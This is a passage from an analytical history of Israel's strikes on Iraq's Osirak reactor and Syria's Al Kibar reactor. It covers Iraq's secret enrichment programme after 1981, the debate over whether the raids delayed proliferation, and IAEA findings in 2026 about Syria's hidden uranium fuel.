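Saddam freed Jafar from house arrest soon after the raid. Richard Wilson, the Harvard physicist who examined the wrecked reactor, dates the release to early July in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program*. According to Reiter, Saddam told Jafar that Iraq could not keep the Israelis at bay "without something to deter them with", and that the goal was now to build a bomb in secret. In the Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Senior Advisors Following the Israeli Attack* (1981), a conversation recorded that October, Saddam explained to his advisers why he wanted nuclear weapons.

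Late in 1981 Iraq created an Office of Studies and Development, under Jafar, to enrich uranium. He later told inspectors that the attack had been a good catalyst and that the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without it. He also talked Saddam out of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Reiter quotes him as saying, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was out of action, while Iraq built elsewhere. Reiter adds that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught Iraq how to disperse and disguise its factories.

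In an assessment dated 17 August 1981, State Department intelligence analysts thought the raid had "set back temporarily" a research programme aimed at a weapons option, but might have heightened Iraq's interest in eventually getting a weapon. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) quotes the assessment.

Iraq kept pursuing plutonium after the strike. It tried to buy a replacement for Osirak, and when that failed, in 1985 it began Project 182, a secret 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor that could have made 8 to 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. The project never got beyond design work, and Iraq stopped it in 1988 to concentrate on enrichment.

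### Separating uranium with magnets

In the second half of 1981, Iraqi scientists compared ways of enriching uranium and chose electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). The United States had used it to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and had since published much of the technology. The main equipment was not on export-control lists. Because it was large and stationary, it also suited inexperienced engineers better than high-speed centrifuges. But EMIS was expensive, needed a lot of labour and wasted a lot of uranium.

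An EMIS machine works in a vacuum. Operators heat a uranium compound into a vapour and knock an electron off its uranium atoms, which leaves them with an electric charge. A high voltage then accelerates these charged atoms, or ions, into a magnetic field that bends their path into a circle. Heavier ions are harder to bend, so they follow a slightly wider circle. If all the ions carry the same charge and pass through the same voltage, the radius grows with the square root of the mass:

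**radius for uranium-238 ÷ radius for uranium-235 = √(238 ÷ 235) ≈ 1.0064**

In Iraq's largest machines the circle had a radius of 1.2 metres, so the two isotopes' circles differed in radius by less than 8 millimetres. After half a turn the beams would land about 15 millimetres apart, in separate collecting pockets.

Very little uranium travels in such a beam. Each large machine was designed for a current of 0.6 amperes, which carries about 1.5 milligrams of uranium a second. If the beam ran 55 per cent of the time, as Iraq intended, it would carry about 2 kilograms a month, of which only 14 grams would be uranium-235. Seventy machines would collect about 12 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, enough for roughly 13 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium after 20 smaller machines had enriched it further.

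Iraq planned to install all 90 machines at Al Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, where a Yugoslav company began building in 1987. Iraq buried the power lines to hide how much electricity the plant used. It also started building a copy of the plant at Ash Sharqat, 200 kilometres north-west of Baghdad, using only Iraqi builders. Albright thinks Iraq wanted a second site so that if an enemy found and destroyed one plant, the other might survive.

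Al Tarmiya never came close to its design output. Iraq had installed eight of the large machines by September 1990, and they kept breaking down. In November, their best month, they made about 150 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 per cent. This contained 6 grams of uranium-235, about a twentieth of what eight machines should have collected. At that rate they would have needed almost two centuries to supply one bomb containing 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. More machines and better components would have greatly shortened this, but Iraq had already been working on the method for nine years.

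The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* reports that Iraq declared a total of about 1.3 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, including the output of the research machines at Tuwaitha. This uranium contained only about 73 grams of uranium-235. In 1989 one small machine produced a few hundredths of a gram at more than 40 per cent enrichment. Hamza said this was a trick to quiet critics of Jafar, who was far behind schedule. Albright found Hamza's account consistent with the production records, which show a sudden burst of highly enriched uranium and then no more.

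### The other enrichment methods

Iraq could have got round some of these problems by feeding slightly enriched uranium into the magnets. With feed at 2.5 per cent uranium-235 instead of the natural 0.7 per cent, each plant might have made 40 to 50 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. Iraq had 1.77 tonnes of such uranium, bought from Italy, but it was under safeguards. A 1987 plan assumed a supply of almost the same size and enrichment. Its author denied knowing where the uranium would come from, and Iraq never diverted the Italian stock.

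Iraq pursued two of the other methods largely to make this feed in secret. In gaseous diffusion, a uranium gas seeps through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. Iraq told United Nations inspectors that it had worked on barriers from 1982 to 1987 and then abandoned the method. It turned next to chemical enrichment, which the IAEA reported in 1996 was meant to supply the magnets.

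| Method | How it separates the isotopes | Position in January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | A magnet bends the lighter ions more sharply | 8 of 90 machines installed at Al Tarmiya, working poorly |
| Gaseous diffusion | Lighter molecules pass more often through a porous barrier | Abandoned |
| Gas centrifuges | Fast spinning pushes heavier molecules outward | A working prototype and parts for many more, but no plant |
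| Chemical enrichment | The isotopes divide unevenly between two substances | Laboratory work and designs for pilot plants |
| Lasers | A tuned laser excites one isotope and not the other | No uranium separated |

The centrifuge group made faster progress because it had foreign help. Its leader, Mahdi Obeidi, broke with Jafar in 1987 and moved his team under Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who ran Iraq's military industries. Between 1988 and 1990 German experts supplied designs, components and advice. Iraq officially planned to have 1,000 centrifuges by 1994, making 10 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, but the head of the programme told Albright that he had not expected this before 1997 or 1998. He may have been understating his progress, since Iraq had bought enough specialised metal and components for thousands of machines.

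### The bomb itself

Iraq told inspectors that it had formally decided to build nuclear weapons only in 1988, when it expected to have its own enriched uranium within a few years. It aimed to finish the first weapon by the summer of 1991. The main site for designing and making the weapons was Al Atheer. Iraq insisted that Al Atheer was a materials plant until October 1991, by which time inspectors had seized documents proving otherwise, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*.

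Inspectors concluded that Iraq could have finished a design for a nuclear explosive by the middle or end of 1991 if it had overcome certain technical problems. The device would have been about 120 centimetres across, too wide for Iraq's missiles at the time. The Al Hussein, an extended-range Scud, could carry a device only 70 to 80 centimetres across, and a larger missile would not have been ready until 1993. Iraq was much closer to a device it could test or deliver in some improvised way than to a warhead it could launch on a missile.

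### Did the programme grow from 400 people to 7,000?

Writers who think the raid backfired often say it expanded Iraq's programme from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Reiter gives these figures, citing Hamza's CNN interview and Jafar's memoir. Hamza had already given them in an April 2001 interview with Daniel Pipes.

The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* gives a range for the later programme's total cost and the staff count that the weapons inspector David Kay gave the US Senate in October 1991. Albright cites a 1993 CIA figure for its size. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*, gives a lower number for PC-3, the code name for a large part of the secret programme.

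| Figure | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 400, rising to 7,000 | Hamza | "Workers" in 2001, "scientists and technologists" in 2003 |
| About 200 | Hamza | The core of specialists |
| 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers | Kay, 1991 | The nuclear programme |
| More than 7,000 | CIA, 1993 | Nuclear scientists and technicians |
| 5,000 | Woodward | People working on PC-3 |
| $400 million, rising to $10 billion | Hamza | Capital costs, without salaries |
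| $5 billion, later doubled | Middle East Policy Council | The whole programme |
| More than $1 billion | Albright | Five enrichment methods |

Kay and the CIA both published figures that support Hamza's 7,000, but they did so years before his interviews, so he may have been repeating a number already in circulation. Much less evidence supports the figure of 400. If it covers only scientists and the 7,000 includes technicians, the comparison exaggerates the growth.

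The spending figures are harder to compare. The $400 million seems to be what Iraq spent on the French reactor and the Italian plants, which it bought as finished products from abroad. The $10 billion is Hamza's estimate for an industry that Iraq had to design and build at home. If Albright is right that enrichment cost a little over $1 billion, spending on fissile material may have only doubled or tripled. Everyone agrees that the programme became much larger, but nobody has shown that it grew 25-fold. Progress also did not grow in proportion to staff and money, because Iraq used much of both on methods that failed.

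### The 1990 plan to use reactor fuel

Saddam invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, when Iraq's enrichment plants were still years from producing enough uranium for a bomb. In mid-August his government ordered scientists to build one weapon within six months, using the highly enriched uranium in Iraq's reactor fuel, which was under IAEA safeguards.

The fuel included about 12 kilograms of French uranium that survived the raid. Iraq also had about 14 kilograms enriched to 80 per cent, and planned to use some 50 centrifuges to enrich it to 93 per cent, the same level as the French fuel. Together, the two stocks held roughly 22 kilograms of uranium-235. That was a little less than the IAEA's significant quantity, and some would have been lost in processing, but it was probably enough for one bomb.

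The work soon fell behind, and it was several months late when American-led forces began bombing in January 1991. Iraq had neither the 50 centrifuges nor the gas to run in them, and the designers still had problems to solve. Hamza said they also considered using the uranium without enriching it further, which would have saved time but made the bomb larger or less reliable. Albright thinks Iraq probably would not have finished a device before that summer, and perhaps not before the end of the year. Reiter considers even this estimate optimistic about Iraq's progress.

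Iraq was therefore perhaps six months to a year from one crude bomb, but several years from producing uranium for a second. Iraq kept the plan secret until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel defected and the government began handing over documents before he could reveal what they contained. By then the IAEA had removed the fuel from the country.

The crash plan makes it harder to claim that the raid kept Saddam from having a bomb in 1991, because nearly half the plan's uranium came from the reactor project that Israel thought it had destroyed. But Iraq would have had at least as much of that fuel without the raid.

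### Why two scholars doubt that the raid worked

Braut-Hegghammer finds that the attack set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced that programme onto a harder and slower technical path. Despite what she calls gross inefficiencies, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. She concludes that a preventive attack can raise the long-term risk that its target will get the bomb. Her policy brief adds that an attack can give outsiders a false sense of security. This happened after the 1981 strike, when the IAEA kept inspecting Tuwaitha while Iraq built its enrichment plants at undeclared sites.

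Reiter goes further and denies that the raid delayed Iraq much at all. He gives three reasons:

1. Osirak was a poor source of plutonium, and France would probably have switched it to low-enriched fuel in the 1980s. According to Obeidi, the reactor's aluminium pipes also had flaws that would have cost about $25 million to repair.
2. Inspectors or French technicians would probably have noticed any large-scale production, and France would then have stopped supplying fuel.
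3. The attack may have strengthened Saddam's commitment. He freed Jafar, expanded the programme and hid it.

The technical evidence supports the first two points well. The third depends more on the memories of people with something to defend, but the dates fit their accounts. Jafar's release and the creation of his office both followed the raid within months, while almost a year of war with Iran had led to neither.

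Without the raid, Iraq might still have begun a secret programme later, especially if inspectors had kept it from using Osirak. Reiter accepts this but argues that the raid brought the programme forward. His reply is reasonable, though he concedes that part of the later effort might have happened anyway.

### The best case for the raid

Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought the United States in 1991. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the war, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the job easier. Ford estimates that the strike gave Israel at least five to ten more years, although he accepts that it may have strengthened Iraq's desire for the bomb.

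Reiter calls Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid the best argued. Tamsett explains that the raid could have caused such a delay by forcing Iraq to enrich uranium, which posed supply, scientific and engineering problems that Iraq never overcame. Without the raid, he argues, Iraq could have used the resources it spent on enrichment to build secret plutonium reactors.

Reiter finds several faults in Tamsett's argument. Tamsett assumed that Osirak could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, far more than most estimates. Project 182 probably began only because Iraq had lost Osirak, and Iraq had done little more than read about how to make the heavy water the project required. Tamsett also thought the raid had made foreign suppliers more cautious, but in the 1980s Iraq bought centrifuge technology from West Germany and an entire EMIS plant from a Yugoslav builder. Reiter is less convincing when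 he says that Iraq would have taken years to commit to a secret reactor, because Iraq had already planned a heavy-water reactor before the bombing.

A better argument for the raid concerns the reactor's fuel. In 1981 France still owed Iraq about 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. France delivered none of it after the attack, and in December it decided to offer only low-enriched fuel for a rebuilt reactor. If deliveries had continued until Iraq held 24 kilograms, the most the contract allowed at one time, the scientists on the 1990 crash plan could have had about twice as much French uranium and might have skipped the extra enrichment that was delaying them.

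France might have insisted on the safer fuel anyway, because François Mitterrand, who had become president the month before the raid, was stricter about nuclear exports than earlier French leaders. Fuel from a working reactor would also have been radioactive and so harder to turn into a bomb. Still, this benefit does not depend on Osirak having been good at making plutonium, so Reiter's technical objections do not apply to it.

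Another major reason Iraq had no bomb in 1991 was that Saddam invaded Kuwait before the programme could produce one. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* estimates that Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded. Albright projects enough uranium for a first bomb by 1995 and for almost 20 by the end of the century, assuming that the plants eventually worked. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. At most, the raid kept Iraq from finishing a bomb before then.

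### What if Israel had left Osirak alone?

One possibility is that Iraq would have used Osirak only for research, under inspection. The CIA estimated that the reactor would have made about 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, which would have been in used fuel that the IAEA was counting. If France had taken no fuel back, Iraq might have had 8 kilograms by 1990. Saddam could have ordered his scientists to seize it along with the uranium, but extracting the plutonium would have been slower than using the uranium directly. Iraqi scientists would meanwhile have gained the experience that Braut-Hegghammer says they wanted.

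Inspections at Osirak would not have kept Iraq from running a secret programme elsewhere. The Wisconsin Project points out that before 1990 the IAEA regularly called Iraq's compliance "exemplary" because its inspectors visited only the places Iraq had declared. A secret programme could have escaped them whether or not Israel had bombed the reactor. The studies from the 1970s suggest that enrichment might still have started without the attack, though Jafar's statement that it needed the attack as a catalyst suggests that it would have started later and with less money.

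Iraq might instead have tried to make plutonium in Osirak and been caught. The French technicians and the physical signs of cheating make detection very likely, but France's response is less certain. Reiter expects that France would have cut off the fuel, and France's refusal to sell Iraq a graphite reactor supports him. But Hamza told CNN that when Iraq asked for a large new reactor and had only three nuclear physicists to use it, the French laughed and sold it anyway. Hamza may have embellished the story, but France did sell bomb-grade fuel to Iraq, which had little civilian need for it.

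If France had acted, Iraq would have kept the uranium already in the country but could not have refueled the reactor. Saddam would probably have turned to secret enrichment, much as he did in 1981. But the world would already have caught him cheating, and suppliers and intelligence agencies would have been on their guard. In the real 1980s, Iraq could pose as the victim of an attack, and many people believed that Israel had ended Iraq's nuclear ambitions.

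The case for the raid is strongest if Iraq could have misused the reactor undetected. Iraq cheated in this way on a tiny scale in the late 1980s, when its scientists irradiated undeclared uranium in the safeguarded Soviet-supplied reactor at Tuwaitha and separated a few grams of plutonium from it. The IAEA found out only in 1991, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. This makes Gruemm's confidence that safeguards would have worked at Osirak look less justified.

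Iraq made about 5 grams of plutonium in secret, but a bomb's worth is 8 kilograms, 1,600 times as much, and would be much harder to hide. Secrecy was also easier at the Soviet reactor, which had no French staff filing daily reports. Hamza had once claimed that Iraq could evade the inspectors at Osirak, but he told Pipes that cheating there was "not so easy" because the reactor had little room for extra uranium and the Italian laboratory could process only small amounts.

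If Iraq had still managed it, the date of a bomb would have depended on how much plutonium the reactor produced each year. Producing 8 kilograms would have taken four years, until about 1986, at the 2 kilograms a year that Iraqi scientists expected, or one year at the 8 kilograms that Israel estimated. Iraq could not have produced much more than that, because on Donnelly's assumptions all the fuel in the French contract would have yielded only about 10 kilograms.

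Reiter argues that Iraq would still have had no working bomb before the Gulf War, because in 1991 its designers had not solved the problems of detonating one. He underrates how much the design work depended on having the material. Iraq says it decided in 1988 to build weapons because it expected to have enriched uranium soon. If Saddam had had several kilograms of plutonium by 1986, he would surely have started earlier, though a plutonium bomb is harder to design than the simplest uranium one. The raid clearly prevented a bomb before 1991 only if Iraq would have hidden production on this scale, which the technical evidence makes the least likely outcome.

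## What became of Syria's programme after 2007?

Iraq responded to the loss of its reactor with a larger and better-hidden programme. There is no firm evidence that Syria did more than hide what remained of its programme. Its reactor fuel stayed hidden until July 2026, nearly nineteen years after the raid, and inspectors reached it only after the government had changed.

### Seven weeks of clearing

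Syria had levelled the Al Kibar site by 24 October 2007, the date of the first commercial satellite image that the IAEA could use after the raid. For the weeks between the raid and that image, the agency relied on images from member states. It concluded that within seven weeks of the bombing the Syrians had covered parts of the ruin, removed much of the equipment and material, and then demolished and buried the rest. NTI adds that they bulldozed much of a neighbouring hill over the remains and put up a new building on top. Al-Monitor reported that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told reporters in September 2026 it was "very possible" that they had also set off explosions to hinder an investigation.

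Israeli and American secrecy made this easier. The IAEA received the evidence about the reactor only in April 2008, seven months after the raid, and complained that the use of force and the late information had "severely hampered" its work. Israel had kept quiet so that Assad would not feel forced to retaliate, but its silence also gave him time to clear the site before anyone asked to see it. Syria could have refused an earlier request, but it would have found a refusal harder to explain away while the reactor was still standing.

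### The inspection of June 2008

On 2 May 2008 the IAEA asked to visit Al Kibar and three other locations that some member states had linked to it. Syria agreed only to Al Kibar. Inspectors spent 23 June there and could enter every building still on the site, but Syria gave them no documents about the one Israel had destroyed. Satellite images showed that shortly after the agency's request, someone had landscaped the ground at the other three locations and taken away large containers. The agency accepted that this might have been a coincidence. Syria put off a second visit, saying first that it had to make arrangements and then that everything depended on the sample results.

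Samples from Al Kibar contained graphite, stainless steel and particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium must have come from Israel's missiles. It pointed out that one sample held three particles but four others from within 30 metres held none.

Some weapons contain uranium because it is very dense, but armies normally use depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. In February 2009 the IAEA reported that the particles' isotopes, chemistry and shape were all inconsistent with munitions. Israel told the agency that it "could not have been the source" of the particles. Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, rejected the agency's conclusion and denied that the inspectors had found graphite, according to Al Majalla.

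The IAEA never established where the particles came from. They were unlikely to be traces of a loaded core, because US officials had said that no nuclear material had entered the reactor. People or equipment may have carried dust to the site from the Syrian fuel plant that the agency confirmed in 2026, but nobody has shown this.

Syria's other explanations were no better.

| What Syria said | What the IAEA found |
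|---|---|
| The building had a missile-related purpose | Its layout, materials and openings did not suit missiles, which would not have needed so much river water |
| The area had too little electricity for a reactor | Buried high-voltage equipment, and pumps that already used a large part of the power a reactor would need |
| The river pumps supplied a civilian water plant | Syria connected them to that plant only after the raid, when it also removed part of a pipe leading back to the river |
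| It bought large amounts of barite, a mineral that improves radiation shielding in concrete, for hospital treatment rooms | The shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the raid |
| Military sites are exempt from inspection | Syria's safeguards agreement contains no such exemption |

Syria cooperated more on less serious matters. Inspectors also found particles of undeclared uranium at its small declared research reactor. After tests contradicted its first explanation, Syria admitted to unreported experiments with tens of grams of a uranium compound. In April 2011 Syria let inspectors visit the plant at Homs that had supplied the raw material, and the agency then treated the matter as routine.

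The IAEA had to assess Al Kibar without Syria's help. On 24 May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, explaining that absolute proof is impossible in such cases and that it had to draw reasonable inferences. On 9 June its 35-nation Board of Governors found Syria in non-compliance for building an undeclared reactor and withholding its design, and reported the case to the UN Security Council. The Council imposed no sanctions over it. By then Syria had begun to descend into civil war.

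### The killing of Suleiman

On 1 August 2008, less than six weeks after the inspection, Israeli naval commandos shot and killed Brigadier General Mohammed Suleiman as he sat with his family at a resort near Tartus, according to Al Majalla. Suleiman had run the Al Kibar project.

Israel could have wanted Suleiman dead for reasons beyond the reactor he had built. In 2007, American diplomats described him as Assad's special adviser for arms procurement and strategic weapons, and noted that he was hard to sanction because so few people knew of his activities. He also helped to move weapons from Iran to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. According to a New Yorker investigation that Al Majalla cites, he was with the Hezbollah commander Imad Mughniyeh in Damascus on the night in February 2008 when the CIA and Mossad killed Mughniyeh with a car bomb. The United States had approved killing only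 Mughniyeh, so the agents waited until he was alone.

His death may have made rebuilding harder, because he had divided the work so that few others understood all of it. His death may also have left fewer people who knew where the fuel was. The IAEA has not established who looked after the uranium after he died.

### Al Kibar and the uranium during the civil war

The jihadist group Islamic State captured the area around Al Kibar in 2014 and held it until 2017. Defenders of the raid often say that it kept the group from capturing a reactor. That benefit is real but hard to measure. If the reactor had run from early 2008, it would have produced years' worth of intensely radioactive fuel by 2014. Islamic State could hardly have extracted the plutonium, but it could have threatened to spread the fuel or damage the reactor. But Assad would have fought much harder for a working reactor than for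 a buried ruin.

Some outsiders correctly suspected that the uranium was somewhere else. In *Assad's Uranium Inventory* (2013), Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst, wrote that unnamed contacts had told him Israel and Western governments were worried about 50 tonnes of uranium hidden near Damascus. Several news organisations ran the same story the next day, some warning that the uranium might go to Iran. Hibbs guessed that it was at Marj as-Sultan, a suspected fuel site east of the capital, but did not know of anyone who had seen it. The tip turned out to be close to the truth, but it didn't help inspectors at the time because Assad would not let them look.

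### From the 2024 samples to the letter of July 2026

In 2024, while Assad was still in power, Syria let the IAEA take samples at three locations connected with Al Kibar. *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (Shetty, 2025) reports that inspectors found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them. Some of the particles were consistent with converting ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel.

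Assad fell that December. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, agreed to give inspectors full access, but his officials said they had no information that could explain the particles. On 17 July 2026 Syria told the agency in writing that it had found a previously undeclared site and invited inspectors to check it for nuclear material.

Grossi praised this as a "courageous decision". American and Israeli officials gave Axios an account for its *Scoop* that makes the decision look less spontaneous. They said that Israel had been watching a store known as "Site 99", where Assad's government had put material from the reactor project. Soon after Assad fell, Israel bombed the entrances to keep people out, and it later threatened to bomb the site again. When the United States raised the matter with the new government, Syrian officials said they had not known there was nuclear material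 at the site.

In the summer of 2026 Israel detected movement in the area and suspected that Syria was trying to reach the material, perhaps with Turkish help. The United States asked Israel not to act and brought in the IAEA. One American official said Israel had never been on the verge of bombing. Israel was evidently still worried about the leftover uranium, although Amos Yadlin, its former intelligence chief, says it was worthless without the reactor.

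### What the inspectors found in August 2026

Grossi and his team visited the store during a trip to Syria on 17 and 18 August. According to Liechtenstein's account, Grossi said they had to "tear down walls" and go through narrow passages to reach the uranium, and found boxes "scattered all over the place". This fits the report that Israel had bombed the entrances, although the IAEA has not publicly called the place Site 99. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* reports that they also saw a location with large quantities of graphite. On 19 August inspectors visited two further locations and found no nuclear material or equipment. Ten days later they returned to Al Kibar, where excavation had uncovered cooling equipment "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor".

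The IAEA sent its conclusions to member states on 1 September. It confirmed that Al Kibar was a gas-cooled graphite reactor under construction and that Syria had made the reactor's fuel at its own undeclared plant. At the store it verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Of this, 55 tonnes were in fuel rods already sealed in metal cladding, and the rest was scrap and waste (Zappei 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*).

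The agency also described the three locations that Assad had kept closed in 2008. According to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), one was for converting uranium or making fuel, one was for temporarily storing construction material, and one was for both temporary storage and "planned reprocessing activities".

### How much fuel was it?

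The core of North Korea's Yongbyon reactor holds 48 tonnes of uranium, so the 55 tonnes in rods would fill a core of that size once, with 7 tonnes left over. Al Kibar may have been slightly larger than Yongbyon, so Syria may have had one load and a few spare rods. Recycling all the scrap would have brought the total to about one and a half loads.

Albright's limit for weapons-grade plutonium, 800 to 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne, and his yield of 0.9 gram per megawatt-day show what one load could have produced:

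**48 × 800 × 0.0009 ≈ 35 kg of plutonium**

**48 × 1,000 × 0.0009 ≈ 43 kg of plutonium**

That is four or five of the IAEA's significant quantities. At 25 megawatts and 300 days a year, the reactor would have taken 5 to 6.5 years to produce it. Syria could have removed the fuel early to get a smaller amount of plutonium sooner, but it would then have needed more fuel rods to keep the reactor running. The stock was large enough to start a small arsenal if Syria had both a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

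Without a reactor, the only way to make a nuclear weapon from the uranium was to enrich it. By Holdren's figures, 73 tonnes is enough for about twelve bombs, but NTI's *Syria Nuclear Overview* says Syria is not known to possess enrichment technology. Axios also raised the possibility of a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Natural uranium would be a poor choice because it is only weakly radioactive, though a dirty bomb made with it could still cause panic and an expensive clean-up.

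The fuel was also much easier to hide than the reactor. Uranium metal weighs about 19 tonnes per cubic metre, so all 73 tonnes, without cladding or packing, would take up less than four cubic metres. It could be hidden in a closed room as long as the government refused to let anyone in. A reactor needs a large hall, heavy shielding and a steady supply of cooling water, and American analysts had noticed the hall at Al Kibar before they knew what it was for.

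### Where the reports conflict

Early accounts gave much smaller quantities. The Associated Press' *UN watchdog excavates suspected Syrian nuclear site as Damascus pledges safeguards* (2026) quotes Grossi as saying "a few tons" on 18 August, before his inspectors had made a full inventory. The later figure of 73 tonnes therefore replaces his earlier one.

An American official had told Axios before the visit that the material included yellowcake, an ore concentrate several steps short of reactor fuel. Davenport (2026) repeated the claim in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. The inspectors who handled the material identified it as uranium metal, and accounts of their report don't mention yellowcake. The official may have been describing what the fuel was made from, or relying on old intelligence.

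Some reports also give the wrong dates and places. The Associated Press' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026), in the version Arab News published, puts the August inspections in 2024 and the uranium in the same province as the reactor. The inspections followed the letter of July 2026, so the earlier year probably comes from confusion with the sampling that Assad allowed. Grossi placed the store outside Damascus, hundreds of kilometres from Al Kibar.

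Davenport makes the opposite mistake about the samples by saying they were taken at Al Kibar itself. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Finds Uranium Traces in Syria Linked to Site Bombed by Israel* shows that Grossi was still asking for help to return there in June 2025. IAEA records show that Syria cleared the bombed site in 2007 and let inspectors visit in June 2008. Davenport instead says that Syria refused them access in 2008 and cleared the site later.

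It is less clear whether the uranium will stay in Syria. The officials who spoke to Axios said Syria and the IAEA had signed an agreement to remove it, and one American official hoped the work would be finished by the end of 2026. About a week later Asaad al-Shibani, Syria's foreign minister, said publicly that the material would remain in Syria's custody under safeguards. Grossi said in September that Syria would have to decide and that the agency was not asking for either outcome.

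These public statements are better evidence of Syria's position than an anonymous account of an unpublished agreement. They don't rule out a later removal of the uranium, which Israel and the United States evidently want. In September it was still in Syria, under the agency's cameras, as Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*.

### Closing the file

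On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board ended the case by adopting a resolution, by consensus, that terminated the 2011 finding of non-compliance (Zappei, 2026, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*). Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia had proposed it (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria's Past Secret Nuclear*). Syria had by then given the agency the missing accounts and design information, so it had met the obligations that Assad had breached. The agency was still waiting for the results of some samples.

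Several governments wanted more. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) urged Syria to bring into force an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared places. In *Syria* (2026), Britain's representative, Farrey, said there was "a wider story to be told" and asked where the material had come from.

Syria's known uranium production does not account for the 73 tonnes of metal. Yellowcake is at most about 85 per cent uranium, so that much metal required at least 86 tonnes of yellowcake. When inspectors visited the plant at Homs in 2004, they saw hundreds of kilograms, about a hundredth of that amount. Syria may have produced far more than they saw, or it may have bought uranium abroad.

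Less is known about reprocessing. The IAEA has found that Syria planned it but has not said Syria built a plant or separated any plutonium. Nobody has published evidence of how far the plans went, or of what was in the containers that left the related locations in 2008. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, said the September report did not supply the missing information about the reprocessing project or North Korea's role.

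Grossi said nobody had asked him to investigate North Korea further. US officials claimed in 2008 that North Korean help had continued after the raid, but did not say whether it was for cleaning up the site or for starting again. Israeli writers have claimed that Iran paid for the reactor, but neither the IAEA nor the US government has confirmed this.

The age of the fuel rods could help to settle whether Syria ever tried to restart its programme, but the IAEA has not said when Syria made them. Rods made before September 2007 would be left over from the project that Israel ended. If Syria made any later, Assad was still preparing fuel after Israel had destroyed the reactor, and may have hoped to build another.

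## Why did Iraq continue in secret while Syria stopped?

Amos Yadlin, the former Israeli intelligence chief, once argued for attacking Iran on the grounds that the Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programmes "were never fully resumed" after the raids. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* called this misleading at best, because Iraq's effort to get a bomb grew after 1981. Yadlin seems right about Syria, though nobody has dated the fuel rods that could show whether Assad tried again.

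The most likely explanation is that Iraq had another way to make fissile material and Syria did not. Several other factors contributed, but some popular explanations fail because they cite causes that came too late. Iraq's secret program can be dated to late 1981, when Saddam set up his enrichment office. Syria is not known to have rebuilt at any time in the 17 years between the raid and Assad's fall, so only something already present in 2007 can explain why it did not rebuild at first.

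| Factor | Iraq | Syria | Did it come before the outcome? | Support for it as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained scientists | Hundreds, unharmed by the raid | Some, number unknown | Yes | Fair |
| Foreign supplier | France and Italy, then German and Yugoslav firms | North Korea | Yes | Strong for Syria, but Iraq also lost its reactor supplier |
| Money | Enough for five enrichment methods | Unknown, possibly Iranian | Yes | Weak |
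| Second technical route | Enrichment | None known | Yes | Strong |
| Leader's commitment | Recorded before and after the raid | No record after the raid | Yes in Iraq, unknown in Syria | Strong for Iraq only |
| Public humiliation | Immediate | Limited until the US disclosure of April 2008 | Yes in Iraq, no in Syria | Weak |
| Surveillance after the strike | Poor outside declared sites | Close | Partly, and it grew over time | Fair, but indirect |
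| Civil war | None | From 2011 | No | Strong, but only for the later years |

### What Iraq could fall back on

Iraq had no enrichment plant in 1981, but it had scientists who had studied enrichment, an American method whose details were public, and a government willing to pay for years of poor results. The 73 tonnes of uranium found in 2026 showed that Syria had plenty to enrich, but there is no sign that it ever tried. Syria could perhaps have started from nothing, as Iraq largely did, so its lack of an enrichment route was partly a choice.

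Syria's known nuclear institutes were small. Al Majalla lists a Chinese research reactor of 30 kilowatts, about one eight-hundredth of Al Kibar's planned power, and a Belgian-built cyclotron that made medical isotopes. Physicists can train on such machines, but engineers get little practice from them in building a plutonium reactor. Syria had not lost its most senior nuclear scientist, Ibrahim Othman, who still ran the Atomic Energy Commission in 2019. General Suleiman, who knew how the secret project fitted together, died in August 2008, but by then almost a year had passed without any known attempt to rebuild.

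A shortage of skill can explain slow progress better than it can giving up. Iraq's engineers were inexperienced too, but they kept working on their magnets for nine years despite making very little progress.

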